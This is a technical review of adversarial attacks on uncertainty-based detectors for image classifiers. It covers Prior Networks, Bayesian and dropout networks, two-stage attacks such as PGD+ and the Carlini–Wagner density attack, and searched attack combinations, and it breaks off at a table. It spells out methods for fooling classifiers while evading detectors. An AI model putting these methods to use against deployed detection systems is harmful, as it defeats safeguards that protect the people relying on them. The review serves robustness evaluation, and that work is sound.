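*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) describes an uncertainty-based detector that held up fairly well against an attack designed to evade it. The detector uses a Prior Network, which estimates its uncertainty in a single pass. The network outputs one positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible predictions. The average prediction for class c is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of all the numbers. The larger $\alpha_0$ is, the closer together the possible predictions lie.

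For two classes, the outputs (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give an average prediction of 0.5 for each class. The first describes a familiar but ambiguous picture and has a mutual information of 0.005, while the second describes a picture unlike anything in the training data and has a mutual information of 0.193. The network computes these values from a formula, so the attacker has no random passes to average over.

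The designers can also train the network to be uncertain on inputs they choose. Malinin and Gales trained one version to be confident on CIFAR-10 and uncertain on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. They trained another version to be uncertain on FGSM images as well, generated during training.

They scored attacks by a joint success rate, the share of attacks that both changed the label and passed the detector. They set the detector's threshold so that the joint success rate equalled the share of clean images rejected. BIM and MIM attacks that ignored the detector reached rates above 90% against both an ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout. The same attacks peaked at 80% against the plain Prior Network and at 15% against the one trained on FGSM images.

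The attack designed to evade detection takes the prediction for the clean image, swaps the probabilities of the two most likely classes, and uses the result as its target. It has no weight to tune. If the classifier gives cat 0.95, dog 0.04 and fox 0.01, the target is cat 0.04, dog 0.95 and fox 0.01. This changes the label without changing the entropy. For a Prior Network, the attack swaps the two largest α values, which also leaves the mutual information unchanged.

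Malinin and Gales ran this attack with MIM for 10 to 100 steps. The budget was 40, apparently in brightness steps, five times the usual 8. The attack produced the target label in nearly every case against the ordinary network and evaded detection completely. Monte Carlo dropout did somewhat better. The attack produced the target label only 45% of the time against the plain Prior Network and 40% against the one trained on FGSM images, after many more steps. The AUC of both Prior Networks fell by about 10 points. Attacks transferred from another copy of the model failed altogether.

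The 45% figure probably reflects a weak search at least as much as a strong detector. Ordinary MIM, with ten steps and a budget of 30, had a joint success rate of 80% against the same plain network. The detector-aware attack had the harder task of reaching one particular label, but an attacker could have used the ordinary attack instead. The result for the network trained on FGSM images is harder to dismiss, since ordinary attacks did badly there too. But a budget of 40 allows such large changes that evasive images almost certainly exist, and Malinin and Gales themselves call for tests with stronger attacks.

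Malinin and Gales changed the training method in their next paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019). They found that the original loss pulled the network towards several incompatible targets on images that could belong to more than one class. Reversing the direction of the divergence gave the network one consistent target, and the error rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 14.7% to 7.5%. The new networks learned to give adversarial images the correct label but a higher uncertainty than natural ones. Adaptive attacks could still succeed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they took more computation than attacks on networks that used adversarial training or Monte Carlo dropout.

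In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) independently tested four kinds of network that output Dirichlet distributions, including the 2019 Prior Network without its adversarial training. They attacked these networks with ordinary PGD, which seeks only a wrong label. None of the four detected the attacks well, even when the changes to the images were large, because the networks assigned adversarial images about the same uncertainty as the originals, and sometimes less. Two of the networks were better at detecting FGSM attacks.

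Kopetzki and colleagues also measured how well low uncertainty identified correct predictions. For the Prior Network, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 92.9% on clean images to 60.5% at an $L_2$ budget of 0.2 and 24.9% at 1.0. Part of that drop occurs because the measure's chance level falls as the classifier gets fewer images right. Still, the results show that the Dirichlet output alone gives little protection. Any real resistance must come from training on adversarial images, and no one seems to have retested Malinin and Gales's version of this training with a modern attack such as orthogonal gradient descent.

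### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate alone

An attacker may also leave the label unchanged and alter only the uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues distinguish overconfidence attacks, which lower uncertainty, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it. An underconfidence attack on ordinary images would cause so many false alarms that the detector's operators would raise the threshold or switch it off. An overconfidence attack is the second half of a joint attack, so it indicates how easily an attacker can lower the uncertainty once the label is wrong.

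Ledda and colleagues compared three losses for lowering uncertainty:

- The minimum-variance attack reduces the variance of the random passes directly.
- The auto-target attack pushes the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class.
- The stabilising attack pushes it towards whichever class the network already favours.

The experiments used PGD with 150 steps and 30 draws per step on CIFAR-10 classifiers, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Against dropout, the stabilising attack lowered both variance and entropy more than the minimum-variance attack did. The auto-target attack lagged at smaller budgets because it had to cross the decision boundary, but it had largely caught up by 8/255. At that budget, all the attacks reduced variance to about 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout and about 0.000001 for ensembles of five separately trained networks.

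The auto-target result matters for detectors because that attack produces both a wrong label and low variance. The result also depends on which image the attacker keeps. Many attack programs save the first image that fools the classifier, which is usually just past the decision boundary and highly uncertain. When Ledda and colleagues instead saved the image with the lowest uncertainty, the uncertainty fell steadily as the budget grew. An evaluation that keeps the first successful image can therefore overstate a detector's performance, even if the attack later finds images that would evade it.

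Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, designed an attack that makes a classifier more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The method, called ACE, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in its current label.
2. If the label is correct, take one step that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, take one step that raises it.
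3. If the step changes the label, halve its size and try again, up to 15 times.

Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only the error rate won't notice the attack. The steps can be very small because no image has to cross a decision boundary. The attacker must know the true labels or have another model that predicts them well.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured the error rate when a user accepts only the most confident share of the predictions, averaged over all possible shares. The table gives this average for ImageNet classifiers. The attacker had no access to the target network and used substitute networks. A budget of 0.005 is little more than one brightness step.

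| Classifier | No attack | Budget 0.005 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, ordinary confidence | 9.0% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout with 30 passes | 9.5% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| ResNet50, ordinary confidence | 7.0% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| Five ResNet50s, average confidence | 6.4% | 27.9% | 38.1% |

Dropout helped slightly, and using 10 passes instead of 30 made almost no difference. The ResNet50 rows are worse partly because the substitutes were also ResNet50s. With full access to EfficientNetB0, a budget of 0.005 was enough to make nearly all of the most confident 20% of its predictions wrong.

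In their tests with full access to the dropout networks, Galil and El-Yaniv also compared gradients computed through the entropy of the random passes with gradients computed from the confidence of a single pass with dropout switched off. The single-pass gradients did more damage at all but the smallest budgets. This agrees with the advantage of the stabilising attack over the minimum-variance attack, and with the success of the 2017 attack that left the variance out. In all three cases, pushing the network towards one class lowered uncertainty more effectively than minimising the uncertainty score itself. A defender who tests only a joint objective with an explicit variance term may therefore miss the stronger attack.

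The two papers disagree about ensembles. Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than a single network, and larger ones more so, while Ledda and colleagues ranked them as the least robust method they tested. Differences between the tests could explain this. Galil and El-Yaniv measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones after one small step, whereas Ledda and colleagues measured how far variance fell after 150 steps, and mainly compared ensembles with dropout. The test by Ledda and colleagues is closer to the actual threat for a detector that sets a threshold on variance.

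### Does adversarial training protect the estimate?

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial images with their correct labels. Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave little protection against ACE. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2026) later reached a more favourable conclusion with a much larger set of models in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*. They attacked 23 adversarially trained classifiers, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. For each image, they used PGD to find the lowest and highest entropy within the budget, and called the difference the uncertainty span.

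They offer a theoretical reason to expect small spans. Suppose that a fraction z of images like this one belong to class A, and that an attack can shift the model's probability by β. In a problem with two classes, ordinary training leads the model to report z, while adversarial training leads it to report

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

When z is 0.95 and β is 0.2, the model outputs 0.77, and its entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.54. An attacker who wants low entropy must then lower it by more. Raising the entropy should also be harder, because it usually requires moving the image towards the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes difficult.

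On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, compared with a maximum entropy of 2.30. This range excludes one model that scored 0.15, which the researchers consider unreliable because its design may mislead gradient-based attacks. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, the average span ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, compared with a maximum entropy of 6.91. Even after the attack that lowered entropy, only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models were overconfident on average.

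The study directly compares an adversarially trained network with an undefended one on image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The adversarially trained network had an average span of 0.25 and the undefended one 2.64, out of a maximum of 3.04. The two networks also had different architectures, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

A smaller span doesn't necessarily make a better detector, because adversarial training also raises the entropy of clean images. The defender then has to set a higher threshold, and an adversarial image may need a smaller reduction in entropy to pass. The overconfidence attack in the study kept each image's label, so it did not test changing the label and lowering the uncertainty together. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), an earlier version of the study, states that its theory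 covers only two classes and that its list of attacks is not exhaustive. It also measured only entropy, because the available robust models are single fixed networks with no random passes to compare.

The study included one detection task, in which six of the CIFAR-10 models had to recognise CIFAR-100 images from unfamiliar classes by their high entropy. Without an attack, the AUCs were between 82% and 84%. An attack that lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images with a budget of 8/255 reduced the AUC to between 64% and 68% for five of the models and to 35% for the sixth.

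## Running attacks in sequence: first the label, then the uncertainty

An attacker who seeks a wrong label and a low detector score at the same time must balance two goals that initially conflict. A sequential attack avoids most of this conflict by first finding a misclassified image and then lowering its detector score. Carlini and Wagner used this order in 2017 against Feinman and colleagues' density signal, and Feng and colleagues later used it against Bayesian neural networks.

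### The two-phase attack on the density signal

Feinman and colleagues compute the density signal from the activations of the network's last hidden layer:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here h(x) stands for the activations, $X_t$ for the training images with the predicted label t, and σ for the distance within which a training image counts as close. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.) The detector flags an image if its density is below a threshold.

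On CIFAR-10, the attacker needs no special method. Carlini and Wagner found that the ordinary C&W attack gave the adversarial image a higher density than its original 80% of the time, although density had fallen for nearly all the long-run BIM images in the tests by Feinman and colleagues. On MNIST the detector did catch the ordinary attack, so they attacked it in two phases:

1. The ordinary C&W attack finds an image with the target label. The detector usually flags this image.
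2. Starting from that image, gradient descent minimises a new objective that includes the density:

$$\|x-x'\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x')+\ell_2(x')\big), \qquad \ell_2(x')=\max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x')-m,\;0\big)$$

The term ℓ is the usual C&W classification loss, and m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The density term therefore reaches zero once the image has a higher density than half of the training images, and the attack then stops adding distortion to raise the density.

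The attack succeeded, but the average $L_2$ distance on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the changes. To save time, Carlini and Wagner computed the density from 100 random training images instead of the whole set. The attack needed little information about the detector. An attacker who had only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender used, succeeded with the same distortion.

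Carlini and Wagner separated the phases so that each could have its own value of c. The best c is roughly the inverse of the slope of the loss, so a value that suits the search for a wrong label may be far too small or too large once the density term is added. This order also helps against an uncertainty-based detector, because the second phase starts beyond the class boundary and no longer has to cross the peak in uncertainty there.

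The second phase keeps the classification loss in its objective, which helps keep the input misclassified while the density changes. Some later sequential attacks omit this loss from the second phase.

### How PGD+ works

Feng and colleagues built their sequential attack, PGD+, from two runs of PGD with 40 steps each:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{steps 1 to 40:}\quad & x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x(-\log \bar y_{k})\big)\\
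\text{steps 41 to 80:}\quad & x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x H(\bar y)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

At every step the attack draws 10 sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predictions to get $\bar y$. The first 40 steps lower the probability of class k, the label the network gave the clean image. The next 40 lower the predictive entropy, H, regardless of the current label. The projection Π always keeps the image within the allowed budget around the clean image. If the budget were centered on the result of the first stage instead, the two stages together could change a pixel by twice the allowed amount.

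Because k is the network's own prediction, the attacker doesn't need the true label. But the attack also pushes already misclassified images away from their wrong labels, and some may end up with the right one. This may explain why accuracy under PGD stayed at 4% to 7% for the Bayesian networks on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, slightly below the share of clean images the networks misclassified.

The entropy stage has no term to keep the wrong label in place, but it usually preserves whichever label the first stage produced. With two classes, if the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, the fastest way to lower the entropy is to raise that probability further. If the first stage fails and "cat" still leads with 0.6, the second stage makes the network more confident that the picture is a cat, and the attack still fails.

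Feng and colleagues chose PGD+ after finding it stronger than both 80 steps of PGD against accuracy alone and an attack on a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty. They give no figures for either comparison. Their published results compare PGD+ with 40 steps of PGD, so any difference could come partly from the extra steps in PGD+.

### Why an attack on accuracy can lower uncertainty

As Smith and Gal noted, an attack on the label alone also tends to lower entropy, because it makes the network confident in a wrong class. Cross-entropy loss encourages this because its slope with respect to the raw output of a wrong class equals that class's current probability. If the network gives "cat" 0.50, "dog" 0.40 and "fox" 0.10, and the true label is "cat", the attack pushes the "dog" output up four times as hard as the "fox" output. As "dog" gains probability, its share of the push grows. The push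 against "cat" also gets stronger as the attack succeeds, so PGD's remaining steps move the image further past the boundary.

This side effect has a limit, because the loss depends only on the probability of the true class:

| Cat (true label) | Dog | Fox | Cross-entropy loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 3.91 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.20 |

PGD does not favor the second row over the first, but the entropy stage of PGD+ does. This second stage should therefore help most when the first leaves the probability spread over several wrong classes. With only two classes, both stages push in the same direction once the label has flipped, so the second amounts to more steps of the first.

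Ordinary attacks have the same side effect on CLIP, a much larger model that classifies images by matching them to written descriptions. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), three attacks lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets. But attacks can also raise uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), FGSM with a budget of 0.05 raised one image's dropout uncertainty from 0.222 to 0.555, and PGD had a more pronounced effect. These results cover only a few images, but they show that an iterative attack like PGD doesn't always lower uncertainty by itself.

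### The four kinds of Bayesian network

Feng and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and Monte Carlo dropout with two other ways of approximating the posterior:

- Parameter-space variational inference (PSVI) gives every weight its own independent distribution and fits all of them to the posterior.
- Function-space variational inference (FSVI) fits a distribution over the functions that the network computes, instead of over the weights alone. Feng and colleagues treat it as the best of the approximations for uncertainty.

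The attacks used the usual budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.1 for FashionMNIST. The detection results below are for a small convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where HMC required too much computation to run. The detector's score was the entropy of the average prediction. Feng and colleagues found no advantage in using mutual information instead.

### Average selective accuracy

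The test set was half clean and half adversarial. Feng and colleagues reported average selective accuracy rather than an AUC. This measures how well the system does if it may decline to answer when it is uncertain. They ranked the images by entropy, rejected the most uncertain ones, and computed the classifier's accuracy on the rest. They did this for every rejection rate from 0% to 99% and took the area under the resulting curve.

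Suppose the set contains 50 clean images that the classifier gets right and 50 adversarial ones that it gets wrong. Accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects the adversarial images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the set has been rejected. A random detector rejects both kinds equally, so accuracy stays at 50%. The worst detector rejects the clean images first, so accuracy falls to zero once half the set has been rejected.

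Feng and colleagues give 87.5%, 50% and 12.5% as the average scores of these three detectors. The figures for the perfect and the worst detector assume that accuracy changes in a straight line, which isn't quite right. When a perfect detector has rejected 25 images, the classifier is right on 50 of the remaining 75, or 67%, whereas a straight line would give 75%. With r as the share rejected, the exact area for the perfect detector is

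$$\int_0^{1/2}\frac{1/2}{1-r}\,dr+\frac12=\frac{\ln 2}{2}+\frac12\approx 0.847$$

The range therefore runs from about 15.3% to 84.7%. In another of the paper's tests, Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers, which the network had never learned to classify, and used PGD to lower the entropy of the house numbers. All three approximate methods scored between 15.2% and 15.3%, close to the lower limit, so the detector rejected nearly all the CIFAR-10 photographs first. This shows that an attack on uncertainty alone can be almost completely effective when it has no label to change.

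The score also depends on how often the attack fools the classifier, so scores for FGSM and PGD are not directly comparable. Under FGSM, an HMC network on MNIST was still 21% accurate, and a random detector would therefore have scored about 60% instead of 50%.

### What the second stage adds

The table gives the average selective accuracy for each method, in per cent. Under PGD, a random detector would score about 50.

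| Dataset | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | PSVI | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | FSVI | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | Dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST | PSVI | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
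| CIFAR-10 | PSVI | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Ordinary PGD pushed ten of the eleven scores below 50 without using any information about the detector. In those cases, the adversarial images mostly had lower entropy than the clean ones, so rejecting uncertain images would have left a worse set than before. FGSM lowered the scores much less because it takes a single step and seldom moves an image far past the decision boundary.

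The entropy stage made the largest difference on MNIST, where it lowered FSVI's score from 38.8 to 17.5 and PSVI's from 35.3 to 20.3. FSVI looked clearly better than dropout under PGD alone but worse under PGD+, so a test with only the first stage would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order for an attacker who knows about the detector.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, most of the damage came from the first stage, the attack on accuracy. PGD alone brought all the scores to within eight points of the minimum, and PGD+ lowered them by at most three more points.

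For dropout on MNIST, the score rose from 24.6 to 27.3 after the second stage. The increase is only slightly larger than the margins of error Feng and colleagues report for the two figures (1.2 and 1.8), so it may be due to chance. But PGD+ also does slightly less harm than PGD here on a second measure, which penalises confident wrong answers. Since neither attack is reliably stronger, an evaluation should run both and keep whichever result is worse for the defender.

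### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST

HMC still scored 60.2 on MNIST under PGD+. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary of the table, which states that all the methods fail and come quite close to the minimum. A score of 60 is about 30% of the way from a random detector to a perfect one. That is too weak for practical use, but the HMC network still tended to be more uncertain about adversarial digits than clean ones. Feng and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that the approximate methods were less robust than HMC.

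A stronger attack may also have been possible. Feng and colleagues kept 100 weight samples from HMC and predicted with 100, but used only 10 in each attack step. If the detector always uses the same 100 samples, an attacker with full access can average over all of them and follow the exact gradient. Feng and colleagues considered 10 enough because their attacks broke the classifiers' accuracy, but that doesn't show that 10 are enough to minimize the uncertainty.

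It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from HMC itself. Feng and colleagues say its network had only 100,000 parameters, but the small convolutional network they describe for all the methods would have more than 400,000. They trained it on 10,000 digits and report its clean accuracy as 99.3% in one place and about 96% in another. On FashionMNIST, HMC scored 41.3 under PGD+, below a random detector, even though the attack budget was a third of that on MNIST. The MNIST result is therefore a reason to test better approximations of the posterior, but weak evidence that a larger Bayesian network would detect attacks.

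### The cats-and-dogs result re-examined

Smith and Gal provided the best-known evidence that a Bayesian detector could work on realistic photographs. They used a ResNet-50 with dropout before its last layer, made 20 passes per image, and reported these AUCs for photographs of cats and dogs. The budgets are in brightness steps.

| Attack | Budget | AUC, mutual information | AUC, predictive entropy |
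|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 | 55.7 | 42.6 |
| FGSM | 10 | 52.9 | 48.0 |
| BIM | 5 | 72.8 | 7.1 |
| BIM | 10 | 70.8 | 6.9 |
| MIM | 5 | 65.7 | 4.8 |
| MIM | 10 | 66.1 | 5.3 |

Entropy and mutual information seemed to behave in opposite ways. Under BIM and MIM, entropy was far lower for the adversarial images than for the others, as the argument about confident predictions would suggest, but mutual information still appeared to separate the two groups. Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful among the measures they tried.

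Feng and colleagues went through the published code and found three errors:

- The network's batch normalisation was in training mode. These layers rescale the activations using averages over the current batch of images, and the code processed clean, noisy and adversarial images in separate batches. A score could therefore reveal which group an image came from.
- The code cut the pixel values of the noisy images to between 0 and 1, although the photographs used a scale of 0 to 255. Nearly all the detail disappeared, the noisy images came out almost alike, and their mutual information was very low.
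- The attack applied the softmax function, which turns raw outputs into probabilities, to numbers that were already probabilities. This makes a confident prediction look doubtful. With two classes, 0.99 becomes 0.73.

The clipping error matters because Smith and Gal counted noisy images as non-adversarial. Suppose half of the non-adversarial images were noisy and all of these scored lower than every adversarial image. The AUC against the noisy half would be 100%, so an overall AUC of 72.8% would require an AUC of only 45.6% against the untouched photographs, slightly worse than chance. The real split may have been different, but the calculation shows how a broken comparison group can produce a respectable AUC.

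The double softmax probably did less harm in this case. With two classes, it changes the size of the gradient but not its sign, and FGSM and BIM use only the sign. The mistake can matter more with ten classes. Feng and colleagues found it in all the earlier studies whose code they examined. One of these studies reported 97.0% accuracy for an HMC network on MNIST under PGD, but the accuracy fell to 2.2% after Feng and colleagues corrected this and other faults.

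With the cats-and-dogs code corrected, selective accuracy stayed flat or fell as the system rejected more images, so the detector did no better than chance. Mutual information had no advantage over entropy. Feng and colleagues did not recompute the AUCs, so there is no corrected figure to compare directly with the 72.8%.

They then tried stronger attacks with a budget of 10/255. Under 40 steps of PGD, the gradients had partly faded, which can make a network look more robust than it is. They avoided this problem with another sequential attack, TransferPGD+. It first attacks the network with dropout switched off, which gives a steady gradient, then switches dropout back on and uses 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. The attack reduced accuracy to 2% and also fooled the detector.

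### When the second stage works against the first

Later work on Bayesian networks has built on these findings, and no one seems to have published a rebuttal. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) accept that Bayesian methods aren't inherently robust, but call PGD+ a heuristic. They propose a more general attack that moves the network's full predictive distribution towards one the attacker has chosen. To lower uncertainty, the attacker chooses a distribution that gives one class all the probability.

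The test used a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST, with pictures of letters as the unfamiliar inputs. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder than raising the entropy of the digits. This matters for detectors because an adversarial image needs low uncertainty to pass. Even so, attacks with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits.

A second paper from the same group shows how much the direction of the second stage matters. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) ran an attack called PGD+, which takes 25 steps to reduce accuracy and then 25 to raise entropy instead of lowering it. The table gives the accuracy of their undefended Bayesian network on MNIST with an $L_2$ budget of 2.

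| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 6% |
| 25 steps of PGD, then 25 steps that raise entropy | 53% |
| Steps that raise entropy only | 89% |

The combined attack fooled the classifier far less often than PGD alone. The second stage raises entropy, which is highest where the classes are equally likely, so it pulls misclassified images back towards the decision boundary, and many evidently crossed back into the correct class. The shorter first stage may also explain part of the gap. This version would not help an attacker evade an uncertainty-based detector, since it makes the images easier to classify correctly and easier to flag.

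Arce and colleagues also attacked a different system, a filter that rejects the most uncertain half of a mixture of digit and clothing images. They raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the clothing so that the filter would discard the wrong images. Feng and colleagues use a different version of PGD+ under the same name, so the results from Arce and colleagues can't be taken as results for that version.

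### Sequences in tests from 2025 and 2026

*Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) divides an attack on an ordinary classifier into stages, each starting from the previous stage's best image. The first stage lowers the probability of the true label. Later stages keep it low while also lowering the probabilities of competing labels, which leaves more for the leading wrong label. The paper's stated goals concern class probabilities, not a detector. But the method concentrates probability on one wrong label, as the entropy stage of PGD+ does, so it might also evade an uncertainty-based detector.

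Recent tests of detectors more often use one joint objective. Zhou and colleagues subtract their batch detector's statistic from the classification loss and run PGD on the result. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, uses four attacks with up to 100 steps, each designed to make the network mislabel the input and the detector classify it as clean at the same time.

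*TriScore* (2026) does more to balance the goals. Its detector is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, and the attack scales the gradients of the classification loss and the detector's score to the same length before combining them. This prevents either goal from dominating just because its gradient is larger, a problem that was one of the reasons for using separate phases in 2017. The scaling doesn't help when the gradients point in opposite directions, as they often do before the label flips. With equal weights, exactly opposite gradients cancel out and the attack stops moving.

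Adding a sequential attack to such tests would take little extra work, because it needs only the two gradients that the joint attack already computes. The researcher still has to decide when to switch goals, or use an automatic search to find the switching point. The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that the best split of steps depends on how much uncertainty remains after the first stage, though forty steps for each goal is a convenient choice.

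## Choosing the combination automatically

Feng and colleagues chose by hand how to split the steps in PGD+. A program can instead choose which attacks to combine, in what order and for how many steps. Most such programs have searched for attacks on classifiers alone, so their effect on uncertainty-based detectors is unmeasured.

### An attack sequence as a search problem

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack sequence as a list of operations. Each operation consists of an attack method, a perturbation budget and a number of steps, and starts from the image the previous operation produced. If the accumulated change exceeds the overall budget, the program brings the image back within that budget before the next operation, so the same limit on total change applies to long and short sequences.

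The pool holds 32 operations: six attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget, six with an $L_2$ budget, 19 with no norm limit, and one operation that does nothing, which lets the search shorten a sequence. The search runs separately for each of the three groups of attacks. The budget and the number of steps can each take eight values, so there are (7 × 8 × 8)³, or about 90 million, possible sequences of three $L_\infty$ operations.

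The search looks for the sequence s that minimises

$$-\sum_x \big[F(s(x))\neq y\big] + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i$$

The first sum counts the images that the sequence makes the classifier F mislabel. The second adds up the steps $t_i$ of the N operations, and α sets the weight of each step. Suppose one sequence fools F on 510 of 1,000 images in 200 steps, and another fools it on 512 in 600 steps. With α at 0.01, they score −508 and −506, and the shorter sequence is chosen because its score is lower. With α at 0.001, they score −509.8 and −511.4, so the longer one is chosen.

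Mao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm called NSGA-II to search for good sequences of attacks. It starts with random sequences, scores them, and makes new ones by recombining parts of the old ones and changing some settings at random. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the search took three GPU-days and found a sequence that reduced accuracy to 49.2%. The best of 100 random sequences reduced it only to 52.1%, no better than ordinary PGD, so combining attacks does not help much unless the combination is well chosen.

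### Results on 11 defences in 2020

Mao and colleagues tested their method on 11 defended classifiers, seven of them for CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. On those seven, the searched sequences reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points more than the best single attack in the pool, and by 0.1 to 0.9 points more than AutoAttack, then the leading standard test. Their larger advantage over AutoAttack was speed, since a sequence found on one classifier and reused on the others needed 800 gradient computations, while AutoAttack needed 4,850. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the sequences beat AutoAttack by about 2 points.

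The reused $L_\infty$ sequence runs an attack that tries several wrong labels, runs it again, and finishes with a version of C&W. It does not include FGSM. Combining attacks that share a loss function, such as PGD and its momentum version, brought little improvement. The reused sequence did almost as well as sequences found by a separate search for each classifier, so a researcher can run the search once.

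Accuracy fell most when the attacks had no norm limit. Two classifiers that tell birds from bicycles had stayed nearly 100% accurate against the single attacks, but combinations found by the search reduced their accuracy to around zero. One such combination adds fog to the picture twice and then runs SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. Because the total change is unlimited, the fog may simply have hidden part of the object.

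Because each search stays within one group, it can't combine, say, a rotation with an $L_\infty$ attack. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) removed this restriction. Its attack, also called a composite adversarial attack, changes hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation angle as well as individual pixels. To learn the order of the attacks, it keeps a weight for each attack at each position, adjusts the weights using the gradient of the classification loss, and then converts them into a definite order. Compared with a random order, the learned order raised the attack success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

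### Mixing attacks by weight

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, replace the choice between attacks with a weighted average. At each stage, every attack in a pool of ten produces its own altered version of the image, and DASH blends the versions:

$$x_j=\sum_{i} w_{ji}\,A_i(x_{j-1}), \qquad w_{ji}=\frac{e^{a_{ji}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{jk}}}$$

Here $A_i$ is the i-th attack, $x_{j-1}$ is the image from the previous stage, and DASH learns the numbers $a_{ji}$. If two attacks with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 set a pixel to 0.50 and 0.58, the blended pixel is 0.52. The pool also includes an option that leaves the image unchanged.

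The weights follow the gradient of a loss with two terms:

$$1.3\,p_y(x') + \big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')\big)$$

The first term falls as the classifier gives the true label a lower probability. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. DASH uses SSIM instead of a norm budget for the finished image, so its success rates aren't comparable with those of Mao and colleagues.

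An average of images that fool a classifier doesn't necessarily fool it. On one robust CIFAR-100 classifier, DASH with a single stage succeeded on 72.9% of images, while C&W alone succeeded on all of them. A second stage raised DASH's success rate to 100% but also lowered the images' similarity to the originals from 0.985 to 0.946, so part of the gain came from changing the images more.

The targets were seven adversarially trained classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the six CIFAR classifiers, DASH beat C&W, the best single attack in its pool, by at most 0.4 points when the images went straight to the classifier. Its lead was much larger when the images were processed first, for example with JPEG compression. Averaged over four kinds of processing and the unprocessed case, DASH led C&W by 15 to 22 points.

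Nafi and colleagues explain that C&W stops lowering the true label's probability once the model mislabels the image, whereas their loss keeps lowering it. Compression can more easily undo a change that only just crosses the class boundary. Lowering the probability further might also lower an uncertainty score, but the experiments don't test this because the processing steps only clean images and never flag them as adversarial.

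### Why the strongest attacks may not combine best

Two strong attacks add little to each other if they succeed on the same inputs. The table shows four attacks on ten inputs.

| Attack | Inputs it fools the classifier on | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| D | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 |

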